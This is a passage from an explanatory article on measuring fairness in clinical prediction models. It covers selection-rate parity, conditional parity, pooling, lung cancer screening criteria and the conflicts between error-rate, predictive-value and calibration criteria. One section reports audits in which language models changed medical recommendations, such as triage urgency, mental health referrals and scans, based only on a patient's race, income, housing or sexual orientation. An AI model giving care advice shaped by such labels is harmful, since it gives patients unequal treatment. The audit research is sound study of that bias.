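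Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model flags 10% of people overall, a group in which it flags nobody needs at least 35 members before the difference is significant. By the same reasoning, the group needs at least 17 members if the overall rate is 20%. Clinical papers often report on groups smaller than this. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease* gives an accuracy of 100% for the four patients aged 40 or over, though the researchers rightly decline to draw conclusions about fairness.

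Leaving small groups out would exclude the patients that intersectional analysis is meant to protect. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that metrics combining unreliable estimates risk becoming nonsensical, while metrics relaxing the standard for small groups risk being morally inadequate. Matos and colleagues list uncertainty and intersectionality among the gaps in the field's clinical metrics.

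Some newer methods use the data to decide which subgroups to examine. The "unfairness tree" in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) repeatedly splits patients on the trait with the strongest evidence of different model performance, correcting for the number of traits tested. It looks for errors in predictions, not unequal selection rates. The smallest subgroups it finds can be unstable, so Neher and Wolfson advise repeating the analysis without those subgroups. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Enock A.B. (2026) looked for patients on whom different clinical models disagree. The strongest adequately powered result came from a broad group with heart diagnoses, and estimates for the narrower heart subgroups were less certain.

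### Partial pooling

Another way to handle small groups is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups and moves the least certain estimates furthest. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) explains that pooling changes the estimates, while corrections for multiple testing only make it harder to declare a difference.

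In a simple version, a group's own rate gets the weight

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

and the average gets the rest. Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between groups, and σ is the standard error of the group's own rate. Suppose that in the clinic the average rate is 20% and τ is 4 points. The group of 60 has a σ of 5.2 points, so w is 0.375 and its estimate moves from 15% to 18.1%. A group of 600 with the same observed rate would move only to 15.7%.

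*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a similar compromise for intersecting groups. A tuning value sets where the result falls between a separate estimate for each group, which varies a lot by chance, and a single estimate for everyone, which is stable but can be badly wrong if the groups really differ.

Clinical trials have the same problem when they estimate a drug's effect in subgroups. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) compared methods across 150 simulated subgroups. Estimating each subgroup separately gave the largest average error but almost no bias. The pooled estimates had a smaller average error but were biased in the 29 subgroups whose effects really differed.

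That bias matters more in a fairness audit than in a drug trial, because pooling moves every group's estimated rate towards the average and therefore towards parity. The clinic's ratio appears to be 0.91 instead of 0.75. If the small group's true rate is 15%, pooling understates the gap by more than half. A hospital that pools should also publish the unpooled rates.

### A suicide-risk model and the group called "other"

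Merging small groups is a cruder kind of pooling. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict a suicide attempt within 90 days of an outpatient visit. The data covered 755,322 visits to a Massachusetts health system, of which 1,141 (0.15%) preceded an attempt. Its fairness analysis combined Asian, Native American, and Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients with patients of unknown race into one "other" group.

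The researchers tested four models, trained and tested on either primary care or mental health visits. For three of them, the selection-rate ratio was below 0.60 by race, below 0.70 by sex and below 0.80 by ethnicity (0.79 for the model that used only primary care visits). The fourth model, trained on primary care visits and tested on mental health visits, had ratios of 0.97 for race and ethnicity and 0.99 for sex. Its false positive rate was 15%, so it flagged about 15% of visits, far more than the others, and ratios tend to be closer to 1 when a model flags more people.

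Josselyn and colleagues warn that some groups were small. Among Black patients, the test data included only one with a suicide attempt in primary care and twelve in mental health care. Counts this small make sensitivity almost meaningless, since with one case it can only be 0% or 100%. The selection rate uses every visit, and the primary care test set had 3,698 visits by Black patients. If the model flagged about 6% of them, as its overall false positive rate suggests, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. Repeat visits by the same patients would make it somewhat larger. The warning therefore applies much less to the selection-rate ratios than to sensitivity.

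The merged "other" group is harder to defend because its selection rate mostly describes patients of unknown race, who accounted for 81% of the group's test visits in primary care and 86% in mental health care. The merger was also unnecessary for some groups. The primary care test set had 1,782 visits by Asian patients, enough to estimate a 6% selection rate to within about one percentage point. The 111 visits by Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients were too few for a precise rate, but the researchers could have reported the count and an interval.

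### Very large groups

In very large groups, almost any difference is statistically significant. If a model flags 20.0% of 100,000 patients in one group and 20.4% of 100,000 in another, the difference is significant at the 5% level, even though the ratio is 0.98. Ferrara and colleagues define a violation of parity as any statistically significant difference, so their test would count this one. They consider this an advantage over a fixed tolerance, which would ignore such small gaps. But a significant result means only that the gap is probably not zero. Whether 4 more scans per 1,000 patients matter is a clinical question, so a hospital also needs to decide in advance how large a gap it would act on.

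A large group's gap looks smaller when a hospital compares the group's rate with the overall rate, as happened with group A. The gap from the overall rate equals the gap from everyone else multiplied by the share of patients outside the group. If a group has 95% of the patients, its rate can differ from the overall rate by at most 5 percentage points, however differently the model treats everyone else. Comparing each group with all the other patients, as Ferrara and colleagues do, avoids this shrinkage.

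Some researchers multiply each group's gap by its share of the population so that tiny groups do not dominate the results. However, this makes large gaps in small groups look small. The 20-point gap between A and B counts as 16 points for A and 4 for B, and for a group with 1% of the patients it would count as 0.2. Ferrara and colleagues found that no single cut-off on this weighted measure separated the statistically significant gaps from the others.

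## Separating differences in need from differences in treatment

A gap in selection rates that chance cannot explain may still reflect good care. In the 10,000-patient example, the model flags group B's patients more often than group A's, but group B's patients are also more likely to have the disease. The main objection to selection-rate parity is that doctors should scan a larger share of a group if it is sicker. In that case, a hospital that equalised the rates would scan too many people in one group or too few in the other.

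Matos and colleagues point out that even a model that made no errors might never reach parity if prevalence differs between groups. Among the 10,000 patients, such a model would flag only the people with the disease, 7.2% of group A and 12.8% of group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.56, which fails the four-fifths rule.

Unequal selection rates are harder to interpret for a real tool because nobody knows the patients' true risks. KidneyIntelX uses blood markers and clinical data to predict declining kidney function in people with diabetes. In one interim review, it classed 34% of Black patients and 17% of white patients as high risk (Behmard, Koshechkin and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression*). Black Americans are about four times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure. The gap in high-risk classifications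 could come from a real difference in risk, an error in the model, or both.

Equal rates can mislead too. If one group needs scans twice as often as another but both get scans at the same rate, the parity test detects no problem. Researchers therefore look for ways to compare people with the same need.

### Comparing patients of the same severity

Conditional selection-rate parity requires equal selection rates among patients who are alike on a stated legitimate factor. If the factor is severity, the requirement is

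P(flagged | group A, severity s) = P(flagged | group B, severity s)

for every level s. Suppose a nurse graded the symptoms of each of the 10,000 patients as low or high severity on arrival.

| Severity | Patients in A | Flagged in A | Patients in B | Flagged in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 | 700 (10%) | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |
| High | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,000 | 550 (55%) |
| Total | 8,000 | 1,200 (15%) | 2,000 | 700 (35%) |

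The model flags B's patients more often at both levels of severity, but only by 5 percentage points. The overall gap is much wider because half of B's patients have severe symptoms, compared with one in eight of A's.

Standardisation measures how much of the gap comes from this difference in severity. The hospital calculates what B's selection rate would be if B had A's mix of patients:

(7,000 × 15% + 1,000 × 55%) ÷ 8,000 = 20%

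Severity therefore accounts for 15 of the 20 points. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining 5-point gap is about 3 to 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The hospital could also calculate A's rate using B's mix of patients. That rate would be 30%, again 5 points below B's 35%. But the ratio of the two groups' rates is 0.75 with A's mix and 0.86 with B's, so the model fails the four-fifths rule in the first calculation and passes it in the second.

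The two differences agree only because the gap is 5 points at both levels of severity. If the model flagged 10% of B's low-severity patients and 60% of its high-severity patients, B's overall rate would still be 35%, but the remaining gap would be 1.25 points with A's mix and 5 points with B's. Statisticians call this an interaction between severity and group, and Matos and colleagues recommend conditional parity only where they expect no interaction. A hospital that finds an interaction should publish the gap at each level of severity instead of a single adjusted figure.

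A remaining gap does not prove that the model is unfair. The nurse's grade has only two levels, and "high" covers both moderately and extremely ill patients. The model in the example is well calibrated in both groups, so the flagged patients in B have a risk of at least 20%, and the remaining 5-point gap reflects risk that the nurse's grade misses.

Matos and colleagues suggest using conditional parity to help find problems in a model or its data, with prostate biopsy as their example. Doctors may refer men with a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood, for a biopsy. If a model recommends biopsies at different rates in two groups, known risk factors should explain the difference. If they do not, developers may have overlooked a risk factor, or the men in the data may be unrepresentative.

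### When the gap reverses

Adjusting for severity can also turn a gap around. Suppose a different model flagged the same total numbers of patients, but in this pattern:

| Severity | Flagged in A | Flagged in B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 420 of 7,000 (6%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| High | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |
| Total | 1,200 of 8,000 (15%) | 700 of 2,000 (35%) |

Overall, the model flags patients in B more than twice as often as patients in A. But for both mild and severe symptoms, a patient in B is less likely to get a scan than a patient in A with the same severity. If B had A's mix of mild and severe cases, its rate would be 11.75%, below A's 15%.

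This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses once researchers split the groups by a third factor. B's overall rate is high because so many of its patients are severely ill. A hospital that saw only the totals might worry that B's patients are scanned too often and raise B's threshold, which would make the shortfall worse.

### Choosing the factor

Using the model's own predicted risk to adjust for need cannot show whether the model treats two groups fairly, because whether it flags a patient depends only on that risk. At a threshold of 10%, the model flags everyone with a predicted risk of 20% and nobody with a predicted risk of 8%, in both groups. Selection rates at each predicted risk are therefore always equal, however bad the predictions. If the model wrongly gave every patient in group B a risk of 2%, it would flag none of them but still pass the test,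 because it would also flag none of group A's patients with that risk, and there would be no patients from B at the other risk levels to compare.

The factor therefore has to come from outside the model, but an outside measure can be biased as well. Suppose nurses tend to underestimate symptoms in group B, and 125 of B's 1,000 "low-severity" patients are in fact severely ill. If the model flagged 10% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones in both groups, it would flag

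875 × 10% + 125 × 50% = 150

of these 1,000 patients. That is exactly the 15% in the first table, so the nurses' grading alone could produce the 5-point gap among low-severity patients. The same error could hide a model that flags too few of B's patients, because the misgraded ones would raise the rate among those with supposedly mild symptoms.

There is evidence that clinicians make such errors. In a study cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), half of a sample of white medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. The participants with these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower.

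Using more clinical factors makes patients within each category more alike, but it also makes the categories smaller, so estimates lose precision, as they do for intersecting groups. With five grades of severity, three age bands and four hospital units, B's 2,000 patients would average 33 per category, and some categories would contain patients from only one group. A regression can estimate a single gap across all the categories, but it usually assumes that the gap is the same in each one, which is false when there is an interaction.

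### Need-adjusted disparities in health services research

Researchers who study access to care faced this problem long before anyone tested prediction models for fairness. In 2003 the US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, published *Unequal Treatment*, a report on racial and ethnic differences in care. *College of Health and Health Care Disparities* lists among the report's findings that minority patients received less pain medication for fractures, less surgery for lung cancer and fewer referrals for kidney transplants.

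In *Implementing the Institute of Medicine Definition of Disparities*, McGuire, Alegría and colleagues (2006) interpreted the Institute's definition of a disparity to mean a difference in treatment or access that health status and patients' preferences do not justify. To apply this definition to mental health care, they statistically adjusted the health status of minority groups to match that of white people, but left differences in income, education and insurance as they were.

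The measured disparity can depend on which variables an analyst adjusts for. Suppose two equally ill groups receive a treatment at rates of 15% and 10%, but the gap is only 1 percentage point among people with the same insurance. An analyst who adjusts for everything in the records would report a disparity of 1 point. McGuire and colleagues' method would give 5 points, because poor insurance may explain why a group gets less treatment but does not mean it needs less. By the same logic, a hospital testing a model should adjust for severity but not for insurance or income, unless these help doctors judge who would benefit.

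### Lung cancer screening

Lung cancer screening shows how such an adjustment affects real selection rates. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that recommends preventive care, advises yearly CT scans for people with a long history of smoking. Eligibility depends on fixed criteria instead of a predicted risk, but it selects patients as a model's flag does. The criteria measure smoking in pack-years, the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by the years of smoking.

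| | 2013 criteria | 2021 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 55 to 80 | 50 to 80 |
| Smoking history | At least 30 pack-years | At least 20 pack-years |
| Current smoking | Smokes now or quit within 15 years | Smokes now or quit within 15 years |

The 2021 change to the lung cancer screening criteria brought selection rates closer together. Among 14,285 people in a US stroke study, 19.2% of Black and 27.2% of white participants met the 2013 criteria, while 28.8% of Black and 34.6% of white participants met the 2021 criteria, according to *Analysis of Eligibility for Lung Cancer Screening by Race*. The ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.83, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. But these rates don't account for how many people in each group develop lung cancer.

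In *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, Choi, Ding and colleagues (2023) applied the eligibility criteria to 105,261 people in California and Hawaii who had smoked, 1,464 of whom developed lung cancer within six years. They also tested an updated version of PLCOm2012, a model that predicts a person's six-year risk of lung cancer from 11 facts, including race, education and smoking history. They set the model's threshold at a 1.3% risk so that the number of eligible people would be the same as under the 2021 criteria.

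The table uses the study's counts to compare each group's share of the cancers with its share of the people eligible for screening.

| Group | Share of cancers | Share of eligible, 2013 | Share of eligible, 2021 | Share of eligible, risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 30% | 16% | 16% | 27% |
| Japanese American | 22% | 27% | 27% | 23% |
| Latino | 11% | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 9% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
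| White | 30% | 36% | 35% | 31% |

The 2021 criteria made 61% more people eligible for screening, but African Americans' share of the eligible hardly changed. They had 30% of the cancers but 16% of the screening places. Under the risk model, they had 27% of the places, with no more people screened in total.

Choi and colleagues compare eligibility with need by dividing the number of eligible people by the number who developed lung cancer. Under the 2021 criteria, the ratio was 20.3 for white participants and 9.5 for African American participants, a gap of 53%. The risk model narrowed the gap to 13% (18.4 and 15.9). The counts for the 2013 criteria imply a gap of 56%, so the 2021 revision narrowed it only slightly.

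The 2021 criteria and the risk model would both fail a plain selection-rate parity test by similar margins. Under the 2021 criteria, 21.4% of African American and 30.2% of white participants were eligible, a ratio of 0.71. Under the risk model, the rates were 35.7% and 27.4%, so white participants had the lower rate and the ratio was 0.77. Only the comparison with cancer cases shows that the risk model's unequal rates are closer to need.

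The comparison probably overstates how well the risk model performs. The original version underestimated risk in several groups, particularly Latino participants, so Choi and colleagues re-estimated its race and ethnicity terms using the same cohort. The revised model may therefore fit new patients less well. The participants joined the study between 1993 and 1996, and their smoking habits may differ from those of people eligible today.

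Eligible people per cancer case is also an imperfect measure of fairness, because it doesn't show whether the people who qualify are the ones who develop cancer. In *Pack-Year Smoking History*, Potter, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 49,703 people in the southern United States who had smoked. Under the 2021 criteria, only 57.6% of Black participants with lung cancer qualified for screening, compared with 74.0% of white participants with the disease. Yet the study's figures imply that Black participants made up about 60% of those eligible, nearly the same as their 62% share of lung cancers.

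The criteria missed these patients because pack-years give equal weight to years of smoking and cigarettes smoked per day, although earlier studies found that duration matters more for lung cancer risk. Among participants with lung cancer, Black participants had smoked for nearly as long as white participants (a median of 43 versus 45 years) but had smoked fewer cigarettes a day (12 versus 20). Potter and colleagues therefore tested a rule that replaces 20 pack-years with 20 years of smoking.

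| Share eligible | 2021 criteria, Black | 2021 criteria, white | 20 years, Black | 20 years, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 37.3% | 51.5% | 71.3% | 62.5% |
| With lung cancer | 57.6% | 74.0% | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| Without lung cancer | 36.4% | 50.3% | 70.7% | 61.5% |

The new rule would almost close the racial gap in eligibility among people with lung cancer. Among all participants, it would reverse the gap, moving the eligibility rate for Black participants from 14 points lower to 9 points higher. However, it would also nearly double the share of Black participants without lung cancer who qualify. Potter and colleagues reply that many of these people have a high risk of developing the disease later. A 20-year rule also narrowed racial gaps in a regional cohort described in *Reducing Smoking Requirements for Lung Screening to Address Health Disparities* (2025).

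Pack-years are also a real example of a biased adjusting factor. The 2021 criteria are based only on age, pack-years and years since quitting, so an auditor who compared only people alike in all three would find identical eligibility for Black and white people. Any model passes such a test for the same reason when researchers adjust for its own score.

Need can also mean how much a person would gain from screening. Someone at high risk of cancer may gain little if they are too ill to benefit from treatment. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups* (2025) used a model to estimate the days of life that screening would add for each person. Among people aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked, a rule selecting everyone with an estimated gain of at least 16.2 days would include 27% of African American, 20% of white, 9% of Asian American and 7% of Hispanic people. The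 lowest rate is about a quarter of the highest, although the rule uses the same threshold for everyone. The threshold represents the same need in every group only if the estimates are accurate for each, and models developed mostly in white populations may not be accurate for other groups.

These figures don't show who gets a scan. Potter and colleagues cite a figure that fewer than 5% of eligible Americans had one in 2022. The review *Racial inequalities in eligibility and access to lung cancer screening* (2025) describes Black Americans as the least likely to obtain screening despite their greater need. Groups can therefore be treated equally when eligibility is decided and still receive unequal care.

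### Identical cases with different labels

Researchers can hold need exactly constant by writing the patient's case themselves. They give a model the same symptoms and test results several times and change only a label, such as the patient's race. The clinical facts then can't explain any consistent difference in selection rates between the labels, so parity is a reasonable standard.

This design suits large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because they accept a written case as input. Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine of them in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025). They presented each of 1,000 emergency department cases with 32 different patient backgrounds, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency,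 tests, treatment and mental health evaluation, or about six per model for each version of a case.

According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, AI models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients. Adding an instruction reduced the bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o.

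*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports the largest effect for LGBTQIA+ groups, for whom the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as for others. The ratio alone does not show how many patients this affected.

Later tests have had mixed results. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on the same pain cases with eight patient identities covering four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others included only a name, such as Jamal Washington or Emily Walsh. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

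The evidence on opioids was weaker. A first experiment with four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often they recommended a strong opioid. A test on six of the cases could not have produced a significant result. Six differences can point up or down in 2⁶ = 64 ways, so even if all six pointed the same way, the p-value would be 2 ÷ 64 = 0.031, which is too high to be significant after correcting for seven comparisons.

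The study does not contradict most of what Omar and colleagues found. It covered pain treatment, while their largest effect was in mental health referrals, and it did not vary income, housing or sexual orientation. Recommendations varied much more between models than between patients. For the same white man, the high opioid dose was recommended in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. A hospital's choice of model would therefore affect patients far more than any difference by race or sex that the study detected.

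*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) audited 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave female patients a slightly better prognosis than male ones, a statistically significant difference of 0.04 on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex.

### Noise and informative labels

Language models sometimes give different answers to the same case. Young and Matthews cite a study in which re-running an identical prompt changed the recommended action in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs, depending on the model. Researchers who count the answers that change when the label changes need to subtract this background rate.

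Comparing selection rates avoids much of the problem. Suppose that changing the label moves 10 of 100 patients from flagged to not flagged and another 10 in the opposite direction. Then 20% of the answers change, but the selection rate is the same for both labels. The drawback, which Dwork and colleagues raised, is that group averages can hide inconsistent treatment of individuals.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) had ten models assign emergency cases involving children to one of five urgency levels, first without a label and then with a single added phrase. They examined how many assignments changed and in which direction. They dropped one model because it gave the same answer in all five repeated runs for fewer than 4% of cases.

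Even a neutral label changed the results. When a phrase described the child as English-speaking, the model Qwen2.5-7B changed its urgency rating in 19% of 352 cases compared with the version without a label, lowering it in 14% and raising it in 5%. When the phrase said the child needed an interpreter, the model changed its rating in 26% of cases, lowering it in 9% and raising it in 17%. The fair comparison is therefore between the two labels, and it shows that this model treated children as more urgent when they needed an interpreter.

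Labels can also contain information that a doctor should use. Qwen2.5-7B rated 33% of cases as more urgent when a label indicated concerns about the child's safety at home, which may be sensible. Aljohani and colleagues therefore counted only changes caused by demographic and socioeconomic labels, such as race, insurance and housing, in their main measure of bias, having instructed the models to ignore these facts. Including housing is debatable, because a homeless patient may be just as ill as anyone else but harder to discharge safely. A difference by housing status could therefore be bias in triage but good judgement in a discharge decision.

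A model could pass a label test by ignoring everything researchers add, so Aljohani and colleagues also added phrases that should raise the urgency. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on triage cases, changed its answer after only 5% of the non-clinical and contextual phrases. But when they added that the child was having a seizure on arrival, it raised the urgency in every case.

### What changing a label leaves out

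Patients from different groups differ in more than their group label, and a model can treat them differently without using that label. The 2021 criteria for lung cancer screening do not mention race, so they would pass an identical-case test, in which only the patient's recorded race changes. Yet in Potter and colleagues' cohort, they missed 42% of Black and 26% of white participants with lung cancer. The risk model that Choi and colleagues tested would fail the same test because it uses race as an input, but it brought African American eligibility much closer to need.

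Names are a more realistic cue than an explicit label, but a name can suggest age or social class as well as race. Young and Matthews therefore used at least two names for each identity to separate the effect of a name from that of a group. They also cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different, sometimes opposite, conclusions about bias.

Changing only the patient's race in an otherwise identical case also misses errors made before the case was recorded. If a doctor underestimates a Black patient's pain and records it as 5 instead of 8, the model receives the 5. Researchers who then change the patient's race to white keep the 5, so the test cannot detect how the doctor's mistake affected the model's recommendation.

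## Conflicts with equal error rates, predictive values and calibration

Once a hospital knows which patients had the disease, it can also compare groups on sensitivity, false positive rate, positive predictive value and calibration. Researchers have proposed equality on each of these measures as a fairness test. If the disease is more common in one group, a model that passes one of these tests will usually fail selection-rate parity, regardless of how its developers built it.

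The table gives the measures for the 10,000 patients at the 10% threshold, assuming that the outcomes match the predicted risks exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 576 | 256 |
| Flagged patients with the disease | 320 | 200 |
| Flagged patients without it | 880 | 500 |
| Prevalence | 7.2% | 12.8% |
| Selection rate | 15% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 55.6% | 78.1% |
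| False positive rate | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 26.7% | 28.6% |

The model uses one threshold for everyone and is well calibrated in both groups, but it finds 78% of the cases in B and only 56% of those in A. A healthy patient in B is also 2.4 times as likely as one in A to have an unnecessary scan. The error rates differ because a larger share of B's patients are at high risk. In A, 256 of the 576 people with the disease had a predicted risk of 2% or 8%, below the threshold, compared with 56 of 256 in B. An auditor would probably call this model fair after looking only at its predictive values, but not after looking at its error rates.

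### How selection rates depend on error rates

Every flagged patient either has the disease or does not, so the selection rate is the sum of two parts:

selection rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

In A, the two parts are 4% and 11%, which add up to 15%. In B they are 10% and 25%, which add up to 35%.

When an outcome is rare, the selection rate is close to the false positive rate because most patients do not have the outcome. In *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, Markus used Dutch primary care records to predict which people aged 55 to 84 would develop dementia within five years. About 2.1% of women and 2.5% of men did. The models ranked patients about equally well in both sexes, but sensitivity and the false positive rate were both higher for women. Since about 98% of each sex did not develop dementia, the models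 probably flagged a larger share of women, even though women were slightly less likely to develop it.

When an outcome is common, the selection rate depends more on sensitivity than on the false positive rate. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (Kaat, Campagna and colleagues, 2026) studied 639 toddlers already receiving early intervention services, 80% of whom had autism. At that prevalence, a 10-point drop in sensitivity lowers the selection rate by 8 points, while the same drop in the false positive rate lowers it by 2 points. Kaat and colleagues reported five fairness criteria side by side because the criteria conflict with one another, but they did not include selection-rate parity.

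### Equal error rates

Suppose that a model has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in both groups, which is called error-rate balance or equalised odds. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's then gives

gap in selection rates = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × gap in prevalence

With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, the selection rates would be 15.0% in A and 19.0% in B. Their ratio is 0.79, which just fails the four-fifths rule. The rates can be equal only if the groups have the same prevalence or if sensitivity equals the false positive rate. In the second case, the model flags sick and healthy patients equally often, so it is no better than chance.

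The term in brackets cannot exceed 1, so under error-rate balance the gap in selection rates is never larger than the gap in prevalence. A hospital can use this limit before it has any outcomes for its own patients. If a population survey put the prevalence gap between A and B at about 6 points, a selection-rate gap of 20 points would show that the model's error rates differ between the groups. It would not show that the model is unfair, since a well-calibrated model with a single threshold produced the same pattern.

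The ratio behaves less predictably than the difference. The table keeps sensitivity at 80% in both groups and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate in both groups | A flagged | B flagged | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 4.5 points | 0.56 |
| 1% | 6.7% | 11.1% | 4.4 points | 0.60 |
| 10% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 3.9 points | 0.79 |
| 20% | 24.3% | 27.7% | 3.4 points | 0.88 |
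| 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 points | 1.00 |

A model comes closer to selection-rate parity as it raises more false alarms. If a hospital switched from a model with a 20% false positive rate to one with a 1% rate, many healthy patients in both groups would avoid a scan, but the selection-rate ratio would fall from a pass to a clear fail.

### The geometry of the conflict

Three researchers at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre show the same conflict as a picture. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, draw a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. If a group's selection rate is fixed, its possible combinations of the two lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, because a model that flags more healthy patients has fewer flags left for sick ones:

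sensitivity = (selection rate − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)) ÷ prevalence

The line is steeper when the disease is rarer. At a selection rate of 20%, each extra point of false positive rate lowers sensitivity by 12.9 points in A and 6.8 points in B. Because their slopes differ, the two lines cross only once, and Bargh and colleagues prove that they cross where sensitivity and the false positive rate both equal the selection rate, here 20%. A model at that point does no better than a lottery. If the hospital drew lots for the 1,900 scans that the model now allocates, it would find about 158 of the 832 cases, compared with 520 using the model.

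Away from that point, the hospital can equalise one error rate but not both. If it flagged 20% of each group and found 80% of the cases in each, the false positive rate would be 15.3% in A and 11.2% in B. If it still flagged 20% of each group but had a false positive rate of 15% in both, sensitivity would be 84% in A and 54% in B.

Bargh and colleagues also consider a model that separates people with and without the outcome equally well in both groups. If the selection rates are equal, the group with the lower prevalence has the higher sensitivity and the higher false positive rate. A clinical model would therefore miss a larger share of cases in the group with more disease.

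They are concerned about audits in which the true outcomes are unknown and only selection rates can be compared, as in a Dutch investigation of checks on student grants. Equal selection rates in such an audit can hide unequal error rates, and selection rates can differ even when error rates are equal. They advise auditors to check whether prevalence differs between groups before interpreting the result.

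The conflict is less strict when an outcome has more than two values. Suppose that doctors grade a disease as absent, mild or severe, and that in both groups a model flags nobody without the disease, half of the mild cases and all of the severe ones. If 12% of one group have mild disease and 4% have severe disease, and the figures for the other group are 4% and 8%, the model flags 10% of each group while treating patients of the same grade alike. If the hospital merged the mild and severe cases, the selection rates would still be equal, but the model's sensitivity would be 63% in the first group and 83% in the second.

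### Equal predictive values

Patients who have the disease and are flagged make up a share of the group that can be calculated in two ways:

selection rate × positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence

In any group, the selection rate times the positive predictive value equals the prevalence times the sensitivity. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, conclude that if two groups have equal selection rates and equal predictive values, their sensitivities must be in inverse proportion to their prevalences. Group B has 1.78 times group A's prevalence, so A would need 1.78 times B's sensitivity.

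For example, suppose that a model flagged 20% of each group and that 28% of the flagged patients in each had the disease. It would find 78% of the cases in A and 44% of those in B. A better model could not remove this difference while keeping selection rates and predictive values equal. Since A's sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, B's cannot exceed 56%, so the model would miss at least 44% of the cases in B, the group with more disease.

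Requiring equal sensitivity as well makes the combination impossible. Garg and colleagues show that with equal selection rates and equal sensitivity, the predictive values differ by

sensitivity × gap in prevalence ÷ selection rate

At a sensitivity of 80% and a selection rate of 20%, the predictive value is 29% in A and 51% in B, a gap of 22 points. A flagged patient in B would then be much more likely to be ill than one in A, and a doctor who knew this would have reason to treat the two flags differently.

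A similar problem arises with the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the disease. If both predictive values are equal across two groups, the disease is equally common among flagged patients in each group, and equally common among unflagged patients. If the selection rate is also equal, overall prevalence must be the same in both groups, which contradicts the assumption that it differs.

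### Calibration

A well-calibrated model can have equal selection rates at one threshold and unequal rates at another. Suppose a different model gave 80% of the patients in each group a risk of 4%, and gave the rest a risk of 20% in A and 48% in B. These risks average 7.2% in A and 12.8% in B, which match the prevalences, so the model could be perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 10%, it would flag 20% of each group, but at 30% it would flag nobody in A and 20% of B.

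A calibrated model cannot have equal selection rates at every threshold if prevalence differs between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove a general version of this result in *The Pokémon Theorem*. When prevalence differs, a model can satisfy at most one of three conditions: equal selection rates at every threshold, equal error rates at every threshold, and a weaker form of calibration, which requires only that a given score means the same actual risk in both groups.

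| Required together | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and equal error rates | A score unrelated to the outcome |
| Equal error rates and scores with the same meaning | A perfect prediction |
| Equal selection rates and scores with the same meaning | No score at all |

An uninformative model can satisfy the first pair of criteria and a perfect model can satisfy the second, but no model can satisfy the third.

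Each fairness test compares the groups on particular quantities, such as the share of patients above a threshold. Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that, if the groups' data differ, a model can pass any finite list of such tests and still fail another, even when prevalence is equal. For example, parity in selection rates at 5%, 10% and 20% does not guarantee parity at 15%.

### The COMPAS dispute

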